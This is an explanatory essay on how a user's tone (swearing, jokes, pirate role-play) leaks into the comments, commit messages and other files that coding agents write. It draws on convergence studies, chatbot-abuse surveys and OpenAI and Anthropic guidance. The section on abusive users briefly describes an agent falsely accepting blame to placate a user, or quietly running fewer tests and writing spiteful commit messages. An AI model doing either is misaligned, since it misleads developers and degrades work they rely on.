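# How a user's tone gets into the code and documents that coding agents write

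## What coding agents leave behind and who reads it

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and works through a software task in many steps. People direct it in ordinary language, which can include swearing, jokes and make-believe. The agent replies in the conversation, but it also writes code, comments and documents, and most people who read those later will never see the conversation. If a comment curses a bug, the agent may have picked up the swearing from a frustrated user.

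Linguists call the style of language that suits a situation its register. An engineer might type "this thing is busted lol" to a colleague and then switch registers to write "The service returned malformed data" in an incident report, and both suit their readers. Choosing the right register is harder with coding agents, because a single request can produce a dozen pieces of writing for different readers.

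### From a request to a changed file

UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of course slides, divides a coding agent's work among three layers of software. The model (Claude Fable 5, for instance) chooses the next step. The harness, a program around the model (Claude Code, for instance), checks that step against its rules and passes it to a tool. Nothing on disk changes until the harness runs a tool. The operating system or an outside service then does the work, such as running the tests or saving an edit. The harness adds the output to the model's context, which is the text the model uses to choose its next step. This loop repeats until the model stops calling tools and answers the user.

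At the start of a session, the context contains the agent's standing instructions, the user's message and usually some stored files that the harness loads automatically. It then grows to include file contents and command output. The user's insults and jokes are in the same context as the bug report, so the model can draw on them when it writes a code comment.

An agent produces three kinds of text. Private reasoning is what the model generates while working out what to do, and it is not addressed to anyone. In messages to the user, the agent reports progress, asks questions and summarizes. Artifacts are what remains after the conversation, such as code, comments, commit messages, documentation and notes. The model writes them through tool calls, so the text of a comment, for example, is part of an instruction to edit a file.

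*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which real developers used coding agents on their own repositories (a repository is a project's files and their history). It counted 355,942 tool calls, 41,622 responses and 11,954 stretches of reasoning. Many of the tool calls only ran a command or searched the code, so not all of them produced artifacts. Still, the agents made more than eight tool calls for every chat message a user could read, so someone who judges an agent's tone by its chat messages is judging a small part of its output.

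Evidence about one kind of text does not carry over to another. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) ran nine leading models as coding agents on five repositories, for 45 sessions in all. Its analysis of those sessions leaves out what the agents wrote between tool calls. That makes sense for a study of how readable the replies are, but it also means the results do not show what the same agents put in their comments.

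"Private" reasoning has no intended reader, but it isn't necessarily secret. Those 11,954 stretches of reasoning are in a public dataset because the developers' recording tool captured them along with everything else.

### Artifacts, their readers and how long they last

Artifacts differ in who reads them and in how long a bad choice of words stays around.

| Artifact | Who reads it | How long the wording lasts |
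|---|---|---|
| Identifiers (names of functions, variables, files) | Anyone who edits the code; for public names, anyone whose program uses them | Internal names are easy to change, public ones very hard |
| Comments | The next person or agent to edit that code | Until someone rewrites the line |
| Error and log strings | Customers, support staff, operators, monitoring software | As long as the code; lines already in a log archive stay there |
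| Test data | Developers, and sometimes the audience of a demonstration | Easy to change, though few people look at it again |
| Commit messages (notes attached to each saved change) | Reviewers, and anyone tracing a fault through the history | Practically permanent after publication |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge a change) | Reviewers, and people who search old discussions | Editable, but email notifications keep the original |
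| Documentation | Users, new colleagues, agents | Easy to edit at the source, harder in copies |
| Instruction files such as AGENTS.md | Agents at the start of a session, and the developers who maintain the file | Until someone deletes the line |
| Memory files (an agent's notes for later use) | The agent in later sessions, seldom a person | Until someone clears them |

Commit messages deserve the most care. Git, the system most software projects use to record changes, computes each commit's identifier from its contents, its message and the previous commit's identifier. Rewording an old message therefore changes the identifiers of that commit and every commit that builds on it. This hardly matters on a private branch, but once other people have copied the history, they all have to switch to the rewritten version, and the old message survives in any copy whose owner doesn't. Most teams would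 rather leave an embarrassing message in place than go through this.

Public interface names are hard to change for a different reason. If a company publishes a function under a silly name, its customers' programs call it by that name, and renaming it breaks them. The usual remedy is to add a sensible name and keep the silly one working for months or years. Changing a log string can cause a similar but smaller problem, since an operator may have set an alert to fire on the exact phrase.

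Both researchers and maintainers read code comments and commit messages. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) describes a long line of research that uses them to work out what developers intended. One work it cites used commit messages to sort commits into corrections, adaptations and improvements. A maintainer looking for a fault does much the same by hand, and would learn very little about what changed from the message "unfuck the billing mess". Developers seem to know that other people will read their code. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) found that the rules users give their agents include an instruction to write code on the assumption that somebody else will have to read and maintain it.

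Other agents read some of these artifacts. *Agent READMEs* (2025) separates documentation for developers from instruction files, which it describes as persistent and agent-facing. The two sometimes overlap, and UT Austin's slides list the README, a project's front page, as reading for both humans and agents. The slides also warn that stale instructions mislead every future session. A rude line in an instruction file goes back into the context each time an agent loads the file, unlike a rude comment, which annoys whoever happens to read it.

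The conversation itself sometimes ends up in the repository. The tool SpecStory exports agents' chat histories as text files inside the project folder, and *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) collected 14,789 such sessions from 1,441 repositories through GitHub's code search. A developer who swore at the agent in one of those sessions has published the swearing word for word, which may be as embarrassing as if the agent had written it.

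### One request in three tones

Take an invented online shop. Its function `retry_payment` charges a customer's card again when the payment provider fails to answer in time. Each charge carries an idempotency key, a code by which the provider recognises a repeated request and avoids billing for it twice. The function has a bug, and a user describes it to a coding agent in plain language:

> `retry_payment` makes a new idempotency key on every attempt, so customers get charged twice. Make one key before the loop, reuse it, and stop after three attempts.

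Now suppose that three other users send exactly these sentences, each with something added before and after.

- The hostile user opens with "What the hell is wrong with you?" and ends with "Try not to fuck it up, you useless machine."
- The joking user opens with "Congratulations to us, we have invented buy one, pay twice" and ends with "Accounting would like its weekend back."
- The role-playing user opens with "Ye be first mate on me ship today, so talk like one" and ends with "Hop to it, or it's the plank for ye."

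The technical content is identical, so the right fix is identical as well. A clean comment on it might look like this:

```python
# Reuse one key for every attempt, so that the provider
# treats a retry as the same charge.
key = new_idempotency_key()
```

A comment that has picked up the hostile user's manner might look like this:

```python
# ONE key. Stop charging people twice, for fuck's sake.
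key = new_idempotency_key()
```

Both versions run in exactly the same way. The second is worse documentation even for a reader who doesn't mind the language, because it drops the explanation of why a single key prevents the double charge. Leaked style need not cost information, though. "One key for every attempt, arr, so that the provider treats a retry as the same charge" keeps all of it and is merely odd. Nor does it need a rude word. "Finally handles retries properly" is printable anywhere, yet it carries the hostile user's exasperation and a dig at whoever wrote the earlier version. (All of these comments are invented, like the shop. They illustrate what could happen and are no evidence that it does.)

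### What counts as leakage

Register leakage occurs when a user's conversational style changes an artifact's register and neither the user nor the project asked for the change.

A style that the user asked for is not leakage, so a pirate comment would be fine if the role-playing user had added "and do the comments in pirate too". The actual message is ambiguous, because "talk like one" does not say where. The natural reading is that it covers the conversation but not the payment code, which makes a pirate comment leakage, but a user who expected pirate speech in both could fairly disagree. Each project has to decide how its files should sound when nobody has specified a style.

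Matching a project's existing style is not leakage either. *From Correctness to Collaboration* reports a rule that agents should follow the patterns already in the code they are editing ahead of any general style guide. That rule concerns code patterns and naming, but the same reasoning extends to tone. If a hobby game's comments are full of puns, another pun fits in, whatever the user's mood was.

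The model's own habits are the hardest to separate out because they can look just like a user's influence. Vals, a firm that tests AI models, found that some models swear without any prompting. According to Wilton's *Sweary AI* (2026), a model called Inkling 2 Small wrote "fuck" 316 times across 50 of 2,655 runs (under 2%), and 241 of those came from two runs that had gone badly wrong. Wilton says the swearing appears in the models' internal record, not in what users receive. Connor Frank, who wrote the Vals report, put it a little more loosely, saying that models swear "when stuck, and mostly to themselves" (quoted in TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing*, 2026). This swearing falls outside the definition because private reasoning is not an artifact and no user set the tone.

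UT Austin's slides describe a milder habit that could more easily reach a file. At the start of a session, agents tend to call the previous implementation a mess and promise to clean it up properly. The slides advise users to treat the scorn as persona and ask for the specific defect. If the hostile user's agent then writes a commit message about "the broken mess in `retry_payment`", the plain-spoken user's agent might have written the same thing, even though it sounds like the hostile user's temper. Nobody can tell without running the same task in plain language, so a single ugly comment does not establish leakage.

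### How often people swear at chatbots

Hostile users are common enough to matter. The best recent figures come from Searchable, an analytics company. NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* (2026) quotes its main result, that 33% of American chatbot users swore at or insulted ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in the past year, and that 19.1 of every 10,000 words they sent were derogatory. Searchable analysed messages, though news coverage often calls the study a survey. 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (2026) gives the sample as 8 million messages, which users shared voluntarily, from September 2025 to September 2026. People who volunteer their chats may differ from people who don't. The same article overstates the finding when it says that a third of users swear "regularly", because a single outburst in a year puts a person in the 33%.

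葉 (2026), in *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*, reports that ignored instructions, wrong or invented answers and misread requests account for 52% of the hostile messages, and refusals and lecturing for another 8%.

Press accounts give different figures for how often chatbots fix complaints that contain swearing. 24 Канал quotes Searchable's staff as saying that, by the end of the conversation, chatbots had fixed 31% of the complaints with swearing and 41% of the calm ones, while 35% and 24% respectively remained unfixed. 葉 instead gives success rates of 24% with insults and 35% without. These look like the figures for unfixed complaints, swapped and misread as success rates. Both accounts link swearing with worse results, but this does not show that swearing causes them, since people may swear more at problems that persist.

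Fokina's *Helpful or Hopeless?* reports a higher figure, with nearly 70% of people having sworn at a chatbot. It comes from a questionnaire about customer-service bots that Tidio, a customer-service software company, gave to over 1,000 internet users and 300 business owners. The questionnaire asked about ever having sworn, not about the past year, so the two figures do not conflict. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* adds from the same survey that people are often rude and polite within one conversation. A user's tone can therefore change while an agent is working with them.

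None of this measures coding sessions. Searchable's 33% is a share of chatbot users, and it can't be converted into a share of programming sessions or of requests that end in an edited file. Research on coding agents has tended to count related behaviour instead. *SWE-chat* (2026), which describes a collection of real sessions that had grown to 707 repositories by September 2026, tracks "pushback", meaning that a user corrects the agent, rejects its work or reports that the result is broken. A user can do all of that politely. In one of its examples, an agent keeps changing the wrong animation setting while the user keeps correcting it. Ignored instructions are among the most common reasons people swear at chatbots, so developers in that position probably swear sometimes, but the chatbot figures can't be used to estimate how often.

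## Deciding what style each file should have

A curse in a payment module and a curse in a pirate's dialogue in a video game may be the same word, but only the first is likely to be a mistake. To say that style has leaked into a file, someone first has to work out how the file should have read. Five questions settle most cases:

1. Who will read this text?
2. What did the user explicitly ask for in this text?
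3. What does the project already do in text of this kind?
4. If the user's request and the project's practice conflict, who has authority over the project?
5. If none of this settles it, what would a competent engineer write?

The user's mood is not on the list. It can affect what the agent does, because a furious message about double charges suggests that the fix is urgent. But the agent can state that urgency plainly in a pull request.

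Knowing who will read a file mostly helps the agent judge how much harm a wrong guess about style would do, and is seldom enough to determine the style. A wrong guess does very little harm in a test file that nobody opens, but a good deal in a message to a customer whose payment has just failed. Considering who will read the file can also reveal readers the agent might miss. Some web frameworks show an exception's text to the public, so a joke meant for colleagues can end up on a customer's screen.

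A request for a style is explicit if its wording applies to the artifact being written. "Write the changelog as a sea shanty" applies only to the changelog. Users who swear at an agent are not asking for profanity in their source code or any other artifact. Users can also request a style by pasting in a comment they like and asking for more like it.

To learn a project's style, the agent should first look for written rules, such as a contributor guide, and then read nearby text of the same kind, since a game can have slapstick dialogue and dry code comments. One old outburst in one file is not a convention, so the agent should read several files before concluding that swearing is normal in the project.

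Often the user owns the project and so has the authority to choose its style. In a shared repository, users can do as they like on their own branches, but the maintainers decide what to merge. An agent can look for clues that a repository is shared, such as the number of people who have committed changes or a code-owners file, which lists whose approval a change needs. If it still can't tell, it should assume that the repository is shared, because a joke is easier to add later than to remove from published history.

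The text can sound like a competent engineer wrote it without being stiff, so contractions and short sentences are fine. A good check is whether it would make sense to someone who never saw the conversation. "Finally handles retries properly" fails this check because a later reader won't know what "finally" refers to.

### The payment fix, file by file

Suppose the online shop has six developers, no written rule about tone, and plain comments and commit messages throughout. None of the three users said how the files should sound, so the files written for all three should follow the project's plain style.

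| Artifact | Suitable wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | `MAX_ATTEMPTS`, `idempotency_key` | Matches the existing names; `retry_payment` keeps its name |
| Comment | "Reuse one key for every attempt, so that the provider treats a retry as the same charge." | The next editor needs to know why the key sits outside the loop |
| Error string | "We couldn't confirm your payment. Please check your order before paying again." | The reader is a customer worried about money |
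| Log string | `payment retry failed: order=1042 attempts=3` | Operators search for it |
| Test data | "Test Customer", order 1042, 20.00 | It may turn up in a demonstration |
| Commit message | "Reuse idempotency key across payment retries" | It is practically permanent |
| Pull request | "Customers were charged twice when the provider timed out. Each retry created a new key." | Reviewers need the fault and its cause |
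| Documentation | "`retry_payment` makes up to three attempts with one idempotency key." | Users of the function need its behaviour, not its history |
| Instruction file | Nothing, unless the user asks for a rule: "Payment retries must reuse the original key." | Agents load it in every session |
| Memory file | "Payment retries: at most three attempts." | A later session needs the decision, not the mood |

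The error string takes more thought than the rest. When the payment provider doesn't respond, it's unclear whether the charge went through, so "Payment failed" might be false, and "Please try again" could lead the customer to cause the same double charge as the bug. The user's joke, "buy one, pay twice", is fine between colleagues but wrong for the error string, because the customer reading it may have just been charged twice.

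Plain wording should not turn into euphemism. The agent writes in the pull request that customers were charged twice, which is embarrassing for the shop but is what the reviewers most need to know. Describing the change as "Improves payment reliability" would be polite but nearly useless to them.

The role-playing user may well want the agent to talk like a pirate again next week. If the agent saves that preference in the memory file, the note should say "pirate speech in chat only". An agent that later reads only "likes pirate speech" might use it in code and documents too.

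These wordings are examples. The agent chooses its own words within the register that the procedure sets, so two runs of the same agent will not match word for word.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's help page on ChatGPT's personalities has the most direct statement about the style of requested files. A user can replace the default voice with one called Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient or Cynical, but OpenAI says that emails, code snippets, social media posts and résumés are supposed to follow the user's instructions and the context. In OpenAI's example, someone who has selected Friendly asks for Python code to calculate shipping costs and gets clear, working code without the chattiness.

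The same page has sample replies to coding requests in each voice. For a simple maze game, the Cynical reply introduces one "so simple it makes Pac-Man look like an epic RPG", while the Efficient reply has no introduction. The samples stop before the code begins, so they illustrate only the conversational half of the promise. They do include some file names, which are plain in every voice. For a text adventure, the Cynical reply jokes about not feeding the game to real astronauts, but it proposes the same file name as the Efficient reply, `space-adventure.html`.

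All this concerns ChatGPT and a setting that the user picked from a menu. To apply it to a coding agent and a swearing user, we have to infer that if a voice somebody deliberately chose should stay out of the code, a voice nobody chose should stay out too. That inference is reasonable, but OpenAI also says ChatGPT should "match the tone and style to your instructions and the context", and half an hour of swearing is arguably context. The page is also not entirely consistent. It recommends the Professional setting for workplace communication and documentation, which would be odd advice if the setting had no effect on documents. Whether models keep a personality within these bounds is a separate question.

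OpenAI gives broader guidance in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the version of 29 October 2026 removed most of the detailed style guidance and organised the rest around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes following relevant social and professional norms and doing work that people can rely on. In most shared repositories the professional norm is plain comments, so this supports the procedure, though only by inference. The procedure also fits OpenAI's stated reason for the change, given in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which is that models should show good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The tone of a code comment is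 nearly always such a situation, because hardly anyone specifies it.

The new guidance on context comes closest to addressing leakage. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that it covers past chats and memories. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and summarizes the guidance as telling the model to adjust to a user's history without overgeneralizing from it or letting it override the details of a request. On that principle, a user's fondness for jokes should not affect how the model handles a request to fix a payment bug. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. That weakness matters here because difficult cases, such as the role-playing user's comments, need guidance more than obvious ones, such as whether a bank's error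 message may contain "fuck".

#### When may context override a default?

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since revised, ranks instructions by their source. Root rules come first and can't be overridden in any conversation. OpenAI's system-level instructions come next, then those of the developer (a company that builds an application on the model), then the user's. Each of these levels can also include defaults. Guidelines come last, and are defaults that context can override without an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz finds this order fundamentally unchanged in the new version.

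In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to speak like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. The user's agent may therefore swear a little in conversation, but the example is about speech and doesn't establish whether the agent may also write code comments like a pirate.

The answer depends on whether plain language in files is a guideline or a user-level default. If it is a guideline, a user's manner could implicitly override it, and a joke in a commit message might comply with the Spec. Overriding a user-level default takes an explicit request. The five questions are based on its being a user-level default, but OpenAI prefers to make as many defaults as possible guidelines, to avoid being paternalistic.

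Agents have good reason to be stricter about tone in shared files than in conversation, because people other than the user will read them. In a conversation, the user both gives the cues and reads the reply, so they can object at once if the agent has misjudged them. A user can waive politeness for themselves, but the file's other readers haven't agreed to that.

OpenAI's ranking does not include repository maintainers as a separate group. The model typically receives their contributor guide as tool output, which has no authority by default in the 2025 version. However, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* says that models may sometimes treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority, when this fits what the user intends and avoids unintended side effects. A contributor guide should normally qualify, since someone who asks for a fix to a shared project presumably wants one that the maintainers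 will accept.

The release notes also describe two principles that OpenAI added for agents in September 2025. An agent should stay within an agreed scope, like a consultant working for a client, and it should prefer reversible actions. OpenAI probably didn't have jokes in mind, but a published commit message is about as hard to reverse as anything a coding agent writes, so the preference for reversible actions is another reason to choose plain wording when in doubt.

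Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. Anthropic wants Claude to adapt its tone to the setting and to take on a different voice on request without changing its values, like an actor playing a part. For work, the constitution suggests asking what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in Claude's position. Its examples of professional conduct include doing careful work even if nobody will check it. The fifth question in the procedure is a narrower version of that test, though the narrowing is an inference, as it is with OpenAI's professional norms.

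Both companies are describing the behavior they want. OpenAI wrote in the 2025 Spec that its production models did not yet fully follow it, and Constantin reports that OpenAI said the same about the 2026 version.

### Hard cases

The text that players see in a comic game should be funny. If a goose runs the game's bank and the user asks for a message to show when a player can't afford something, "Honk! Insufficient breadcrumbs" is right, and "Error: insufficient funds" fails to do the job. The agent should check the style of the game's code comments separately, because they may be quite dry. Even a funny message has to be informative, so if a save file is corrupt, the goose can joke about it, but the message should also tell the player that their progress is gone.

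In a private hobby project, the user is the only reader and has all the authority. If they have filled their files with swearing, the agent can do the same. The choice is less clear when the repository is empty and the user swears cheerfully in chat. Applied strictly, the procedure gives plain comments, because there is no request or existing practice to follow. But the reason for strictness was that other people would read the file, which doesn't apply here, so the agent could fairly take the user's manner as a sign of what they like. A wrong guess does little harm either way, though private projects sometimes become public, usually with their version history.

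**Pirate comments in a shared repository.** Now the role-playing user says, "and do the comments in pirate too". This explicit request conflicts with the shop's plain style, so what the agent should do depends on who has authority to decide. If the change is going to human reviewers, the agent can write the pirate comments and leave the decision to them, mentioning once that the rest of the code is plain and a reviewer may object. If the agent can merge the change itself, or the project has a written rule against such comments, it should raise the conflict before it writes anything.

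The passages of the 2026 Spec that Mowshowitz quotes support giving the warning and then leaving the choice to the user. In one of OpenAI's examples, someone might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility, but should not treat its guess about what the person will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. This case is similar, except that the comments will also affect the user's colleagues.

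**An insulting function name.** A user asks for a new function called `fix_daves_garbage`. Unlike the pirate comments, this name insults someone, and Dave will probably read it. It also doesn't describe what the function does. In a shared repository, the agent should write the function, name it something like `normalize_invoice_dates`, and tell the user why it didn't use the insult. In a private project where the user is making fun of their own old code, the agent can use the name they asked for.

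If a function named `fix_daves_garbage` already exists and the user asks the agent to fix a bug in it, the agent should keep the name. Renaming the function would mean changing every call to it, which the user didn't ask for. The agent can point out the name in chat.

A design record explains what a team decided and why. Suppose the shop's biggest client wrote, "If this damn thing charges anyone twice again, we're gone." A good entry would be "The client requires that a retry never create a second charge, and will leave if it happens again." This drops the "damn" but keeps the threat, so the team can see how much the requirement matters. "The client expressed concerns about duplicate charges" is worse than the original outburst because it leaves out both the requirement and the consequence.

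When a file needs someone's exact words, as in an incident timeline or a dispute over what the client asked for, the agent should put them in quotation marks and name the person who said them. A labelled quotation is not register leakage, because readers can see whose tone it is.

**A review bot with a comic voice.** A team sets up a bot to review pull requests in the character of a tired ship's cat. The team chose the voice, so the jokes are fine as long as each review identifies the fault, gives its location and explains how to fix it. Readers must also be able to tell how serious a fault is, because if the bot reports a security hole in the same tone as a missing space, somebody will eventually merge the security hole.

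OpenAI describes its Cynical personality as irreverent but not hostile, and direct when it matters, which would suit the cat too. The jokes should be about the code, particularly when the author is a newcomer who has never encountered the bot and didn't vote for it.

The cat's voice can also get from the review into the project. Many review tools let the author accept a suggested edit with one click, which makes the suggested lines part of the code, so they should be in the code's style. Some projects also combine all the commits in a pull request into one when they merge it and use the pull request's description as the new commit's message, so any jokes the cat wrote in the description become part of the project's permanent history.

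### What can change in the conversation

Chat replies can adapt to the user's tone much more freely than files can, because the reader is the user in the conversation. Model developers encourage this. In January 2026, OpenAI changed the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant to make it more conversational and better at adapting its tone to context, according to its release notes. A coding agent can joke with a user who jokes, or play first mate to one who talks like a pirate captain, but it still has to report the facts. If it says "She be seaworthy, cap'n", it should also say which tests passed.

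Abuse is harder to answer well. A hostile message usually contains a complaint, which the agent should deal with first. It might write: "You're right, customers could still be charged twice. The loop created a new key on every attempt. I've moved that out of the loop, and the retry tests pass." One short admission is enough. A long apology would make an angry person scroll further to find out whether the bug is fixed, and a lecture on manners would be worse.

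Angry users can also be mistaken. If the agent's change did not cause the fault, the agent should say so and show the evidence. Constantin reports that the new Spec tells the model not to say what it thinks people want to hear, and falsely accepting blame to calm a user would do that. It could also send the next developer looking for the bug in the wrong place.

Anthropic's constitution leaves Claude free to set boundaries openly in cases of insult, malice or sustained abuse, for example by saying "I'll keep working on the retry bug, but please stop the insults." An agent must not express the boundary through the work, such as by running fewer tests or writing a commit message that complains about the user. If the session has to end, the agent should leave the files in a usable state and list what remains to be done.

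Excessive meekness can also get into what an agent writes. After a user shouts at it, an agent might write "Fix my stupid mistake, sorry" in a commit message, or begin a comment with "As you rightly pointed out". These phrases respond to the argument with the user and contain nothing useful to a maintainer.

### Does a plain default override users?

One could object that this imposes one polite office voice on everybody. People have always put jokes, grumbling and personality into their code, and finding them is part of the pleasure of reading an old open-source project. A few models now write for an enormous number of projects, so they can flatten far more of them than a single dull engineer could. A games studio and a hospital would also mean different things by "professional". OpenAI's own documents give this objection some support. The company wants most defaults to yield to context,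 and in the passages that Mowshowitz quotes it warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants.

The plain default applies only when the user hasn't asked for a style and there is no established convention to follow. A user who wants jokes in the comments can still get them with a one-sentence request. A user's bad mood alone would no longer set the tone of shared files, a change that few users would mind and their colleagues would welcome.

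That reply is weaker for new projects, because they have no conventions yet and most users will never think to state one. The agent writes plain comments, later agents match them, and after a year the project has a house style that nobody chose. An agent could ask about tone at the start of a project with an obvious character, such as the goose game, but asking every time would be tiresome. Writing plainly by default probably does lose some of the user's tone. That loss is acceptable where strangers will read the files, but much less clearly so where they won't.

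Agents can also make the opposite mistake and remove style that somebody wanted. An agent told to keep everything professional might tidy up the goose's dialogue, or delete a sardonic comment that was the only warning about a real hazard. It might replace the swear words in the tests for a profanity filter, which would leave the filter with nothing to detect. Even harmless tidying makes review harder, because the reviewer has to find a three-line payment fix among forty reworded comments. An agent fixing the payment bug should leave the old jokes in place.

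## How a user's style gets into an agent's writing

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each one based on everything in its context. It writes code comments the same way it writes chat replies. It receives the technical part of a user's message together with the rest, so it has to learn in training that an insult in the message is irrelevant to a code comment.

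The explanation of leakage has four parts, and the evidence for them is uneven:

1. The user's words stay in the context while the agent edits files. This follows from how agents work.
2. Those words pull the model's own wording towards them. Experiments show this for chat.
3. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, which can reward agreeing with users and placating angry ones. That this affects files is an inference.
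4. Users who give an agent a character to play seldom say where the performance should stop. In one experiment, a model took a character into its replies to coding requests. That the character also gets into comments is an inference.

Context affects at least one feature of code style, its length. In *Show and Tell* (2025), code written for programming tasks averaged 2,560 tokens without a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a model's context). The average fell to 1,113 with a system prompt giving a few principles for minimal code, 2,036 with sample code, and 759 with both. Swearing is neither an instruction about code nor a sample of it, so it probably affects code style less than either.

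### How much models mirror the other speaker

People tend to shift their wording towards that of the person they are talking to, largely without noticing. This is called linguistic convergence. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) tested for it in sixteen models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Half were pretrained models, trained only to continue text, and half were instruction-tuned versions of the same models, trained further to respond to requests.

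The researchers took English conversations from three collections: everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews. From the sixth turn on, a model replaced one of the two speakers. They compared the model's lines with what the original speaker had said at the same point, and with lines picked at random from the same collection.

To score function words, they used a formula for how closely two turns match:

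> LSM = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

Here *a* is the share of a class of words in the reply, and *b* is its share in the previous turn. If negations make up 4% of the reply and 6% of the previous turn, the score is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. If they make up 2% of the reply instead, the score drops to 1 − 4/8 = 0.5.

The models' average function-word scores were better than those of the random lines in 44 of the 48 combinations of model and collection. In 38 of the 48, the models also reused significantly more of the previous turn's words than the human speakers did. The study's results on reply length deserve less weight, because each of the sixteen models has identical length scores for the film scripts and the radio interviews, to five decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

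Instruction-tuned models generally mirrored less than pretrained ones. On everyday dialogues, the largest Gemma model scored 0.566 for function words before tuning and 0.493 after, while people scored 0.538 and random lines 0.505. Proper nouns were an exception. The tuned Gemma model's proper nouns had a 6.7% overlap with those in the previous turn, compared with 1.5% for people.

This is some evidence against the idea that models copy users because training rewards pleasing them, since tuned models should then mirror more. Blevins and colleagues suggest instead that mirroring comes from pretraining on complete documents, often by a single author, in which later sentences match the style of earlier ones. They did not test this. If they are right, training to please users may do more to explain why models apologize than why they copy a user's style.

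The matching formula can also count a coincidence as mirroring. The largest pretrained Llama model used few quantifiers, such as "some" and "many", whether or not the previous speaker had used one. Most human lines in the collection had none either, so the model's low use of them looked like mirroring.

### What ChatGPT's users got back

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, applied a measure that allows for such habits to real chats from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations between people and ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. She sampled up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages: English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Chinese and Turkish. For comparison, she scored two English collections of conversations between people, DailyDialog (everyday dialogues) and Ubuntu (technical support chats).

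The measure asks how much more often speaker B uses a feature *t* when speaker A has just used it:

> Conv(B → A, t) = P(B's reply has t, given that A's message has t) − P(B's reply has t)

Suppose a user and a model have 100 exchanges, and the user's message contains a negation in 40 of them. The model's reply contains a negation in 50 exchanges, including 30 of those 40. Its score is 30/40 − 50/100 = 0.25, so it uses negation more when the user does. If the 50 had included only 20 of those 40, the score would be zero. A model that wrote "not" in every reply would also score zero, because its use of negation wouldn't depend on the user's.

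The English results were as follows. "Function words" is an average over nine classes, two of which have their own rows.

| Feature | ChatGPT towards user | User towards ChatGPT | DailyDialog speakers | Ubuntu, person asking for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function words | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.022 |
| Negations | 0.213 | 0.081 | −0.005 | 0.012 |
| Prepositions | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.019 |
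| Common nouns | 0.442 | 0.141 | 0.132 | 0.104 |

ChatGPT mirrored its users about twice as much as they mirrored it on function words, and about three times as much on nouns. The users mirrored ChatGPT roughly as much as people mirror each other. The gap between ChatGPT and its users appeared in all eight languages. ChatGPT's function-word scores ranged from 0.048 in Portuguese to 0.135 in Italian and were 95% to 213% above its users' scores. Its noun scores were 214% to 330% above theirs. Blevins found no consistent rise or fall in mirroring during a conversation, so it doesn't seem to need a long session to build up.

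The noun figure probably overstates the effect on style. The 100 English nouns that she tracked include "file", "code", "function" and "error", which an answer may repeat simply because it is on the same topic as the question. She kept only nouns that have a synonym, so that each would represent a choice of word, but programmers rarely use a synonym for "function". Topic can't explain the whole gap, because people in the Ubuntu chats also discussed files and scored only 0.104. ChatGPT's long answers, which often restate the question, might explain some of the rest.

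Small scores for common words can understate convergence. The score can't exceed one minus the speaker's usual rate of using that type of word. Nearly every long reply contains a preposition, so the score for prepositions must be small. The score for negation can be higher because many replies contain none.

Both studies used models much older than those in current coding agents, and neither scored swearing, jokes or character voices.

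### How clean text can still mirror a user

Function words are the small words that connect the parts of a sentence, such as "the", "we", "not" and "but". Writers seldom choose them deliberately, because they follow from the structure of the sentence. A model can therefore adopt a user's sentence structure without repeating any of the user's distinctive words.

The hostile user's message ends with an order not to do something. An agent might then write the comment "Do not create a key inside the loop" instead of "Create the key before the loop". Both comments are polite and correct, but the first is a prohibition, like the user's last sentence. The joking user says "we have invented buy one, pay twice", and a later comment might also use "we", as in "We reuse the key". A search for swear words or jokes would miss both the prohibition and the "we".

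Neither comment proves anything by itself, since programmers often write "we" and "do not" in comments. Negation can also come from the subject, because people who complain say that something doesn't work, and an accurate answer has to say what wasn't working. Some of ChatGPT's score of 0.213 may therefore come from its answers being relevant to the complaint.

### The four forms leakage takes

A user's style can show in a file in four ways. The examples are invented.

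| Form | Example | What the agent has done |
|---|---|---|
| Copied words | `# No more buy one, pay twice` | Reused the user's own phrase |
| Answering tone | `# Sorry. The key really is created only once now` | Replied to the user inside the file |
| Invented character voice | `# Belay that second charge, ye scurvy loop` | Made up new words to suit a part |
| Record of the dispute | `# Changed after the user got angry about double charges` | Reported what happened in the chat |

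An agent uses an answering tone when it reacts to the user's tone instead of copying it. For example, when the user attacks, the agent apologises or defends itself by insisting that the code is correct. A measure of convergence would not detect the apology, because the hostile user never said "sorry". It would also not detect most of the pirate comment, because the user never wrote "belay" or "scurvy".

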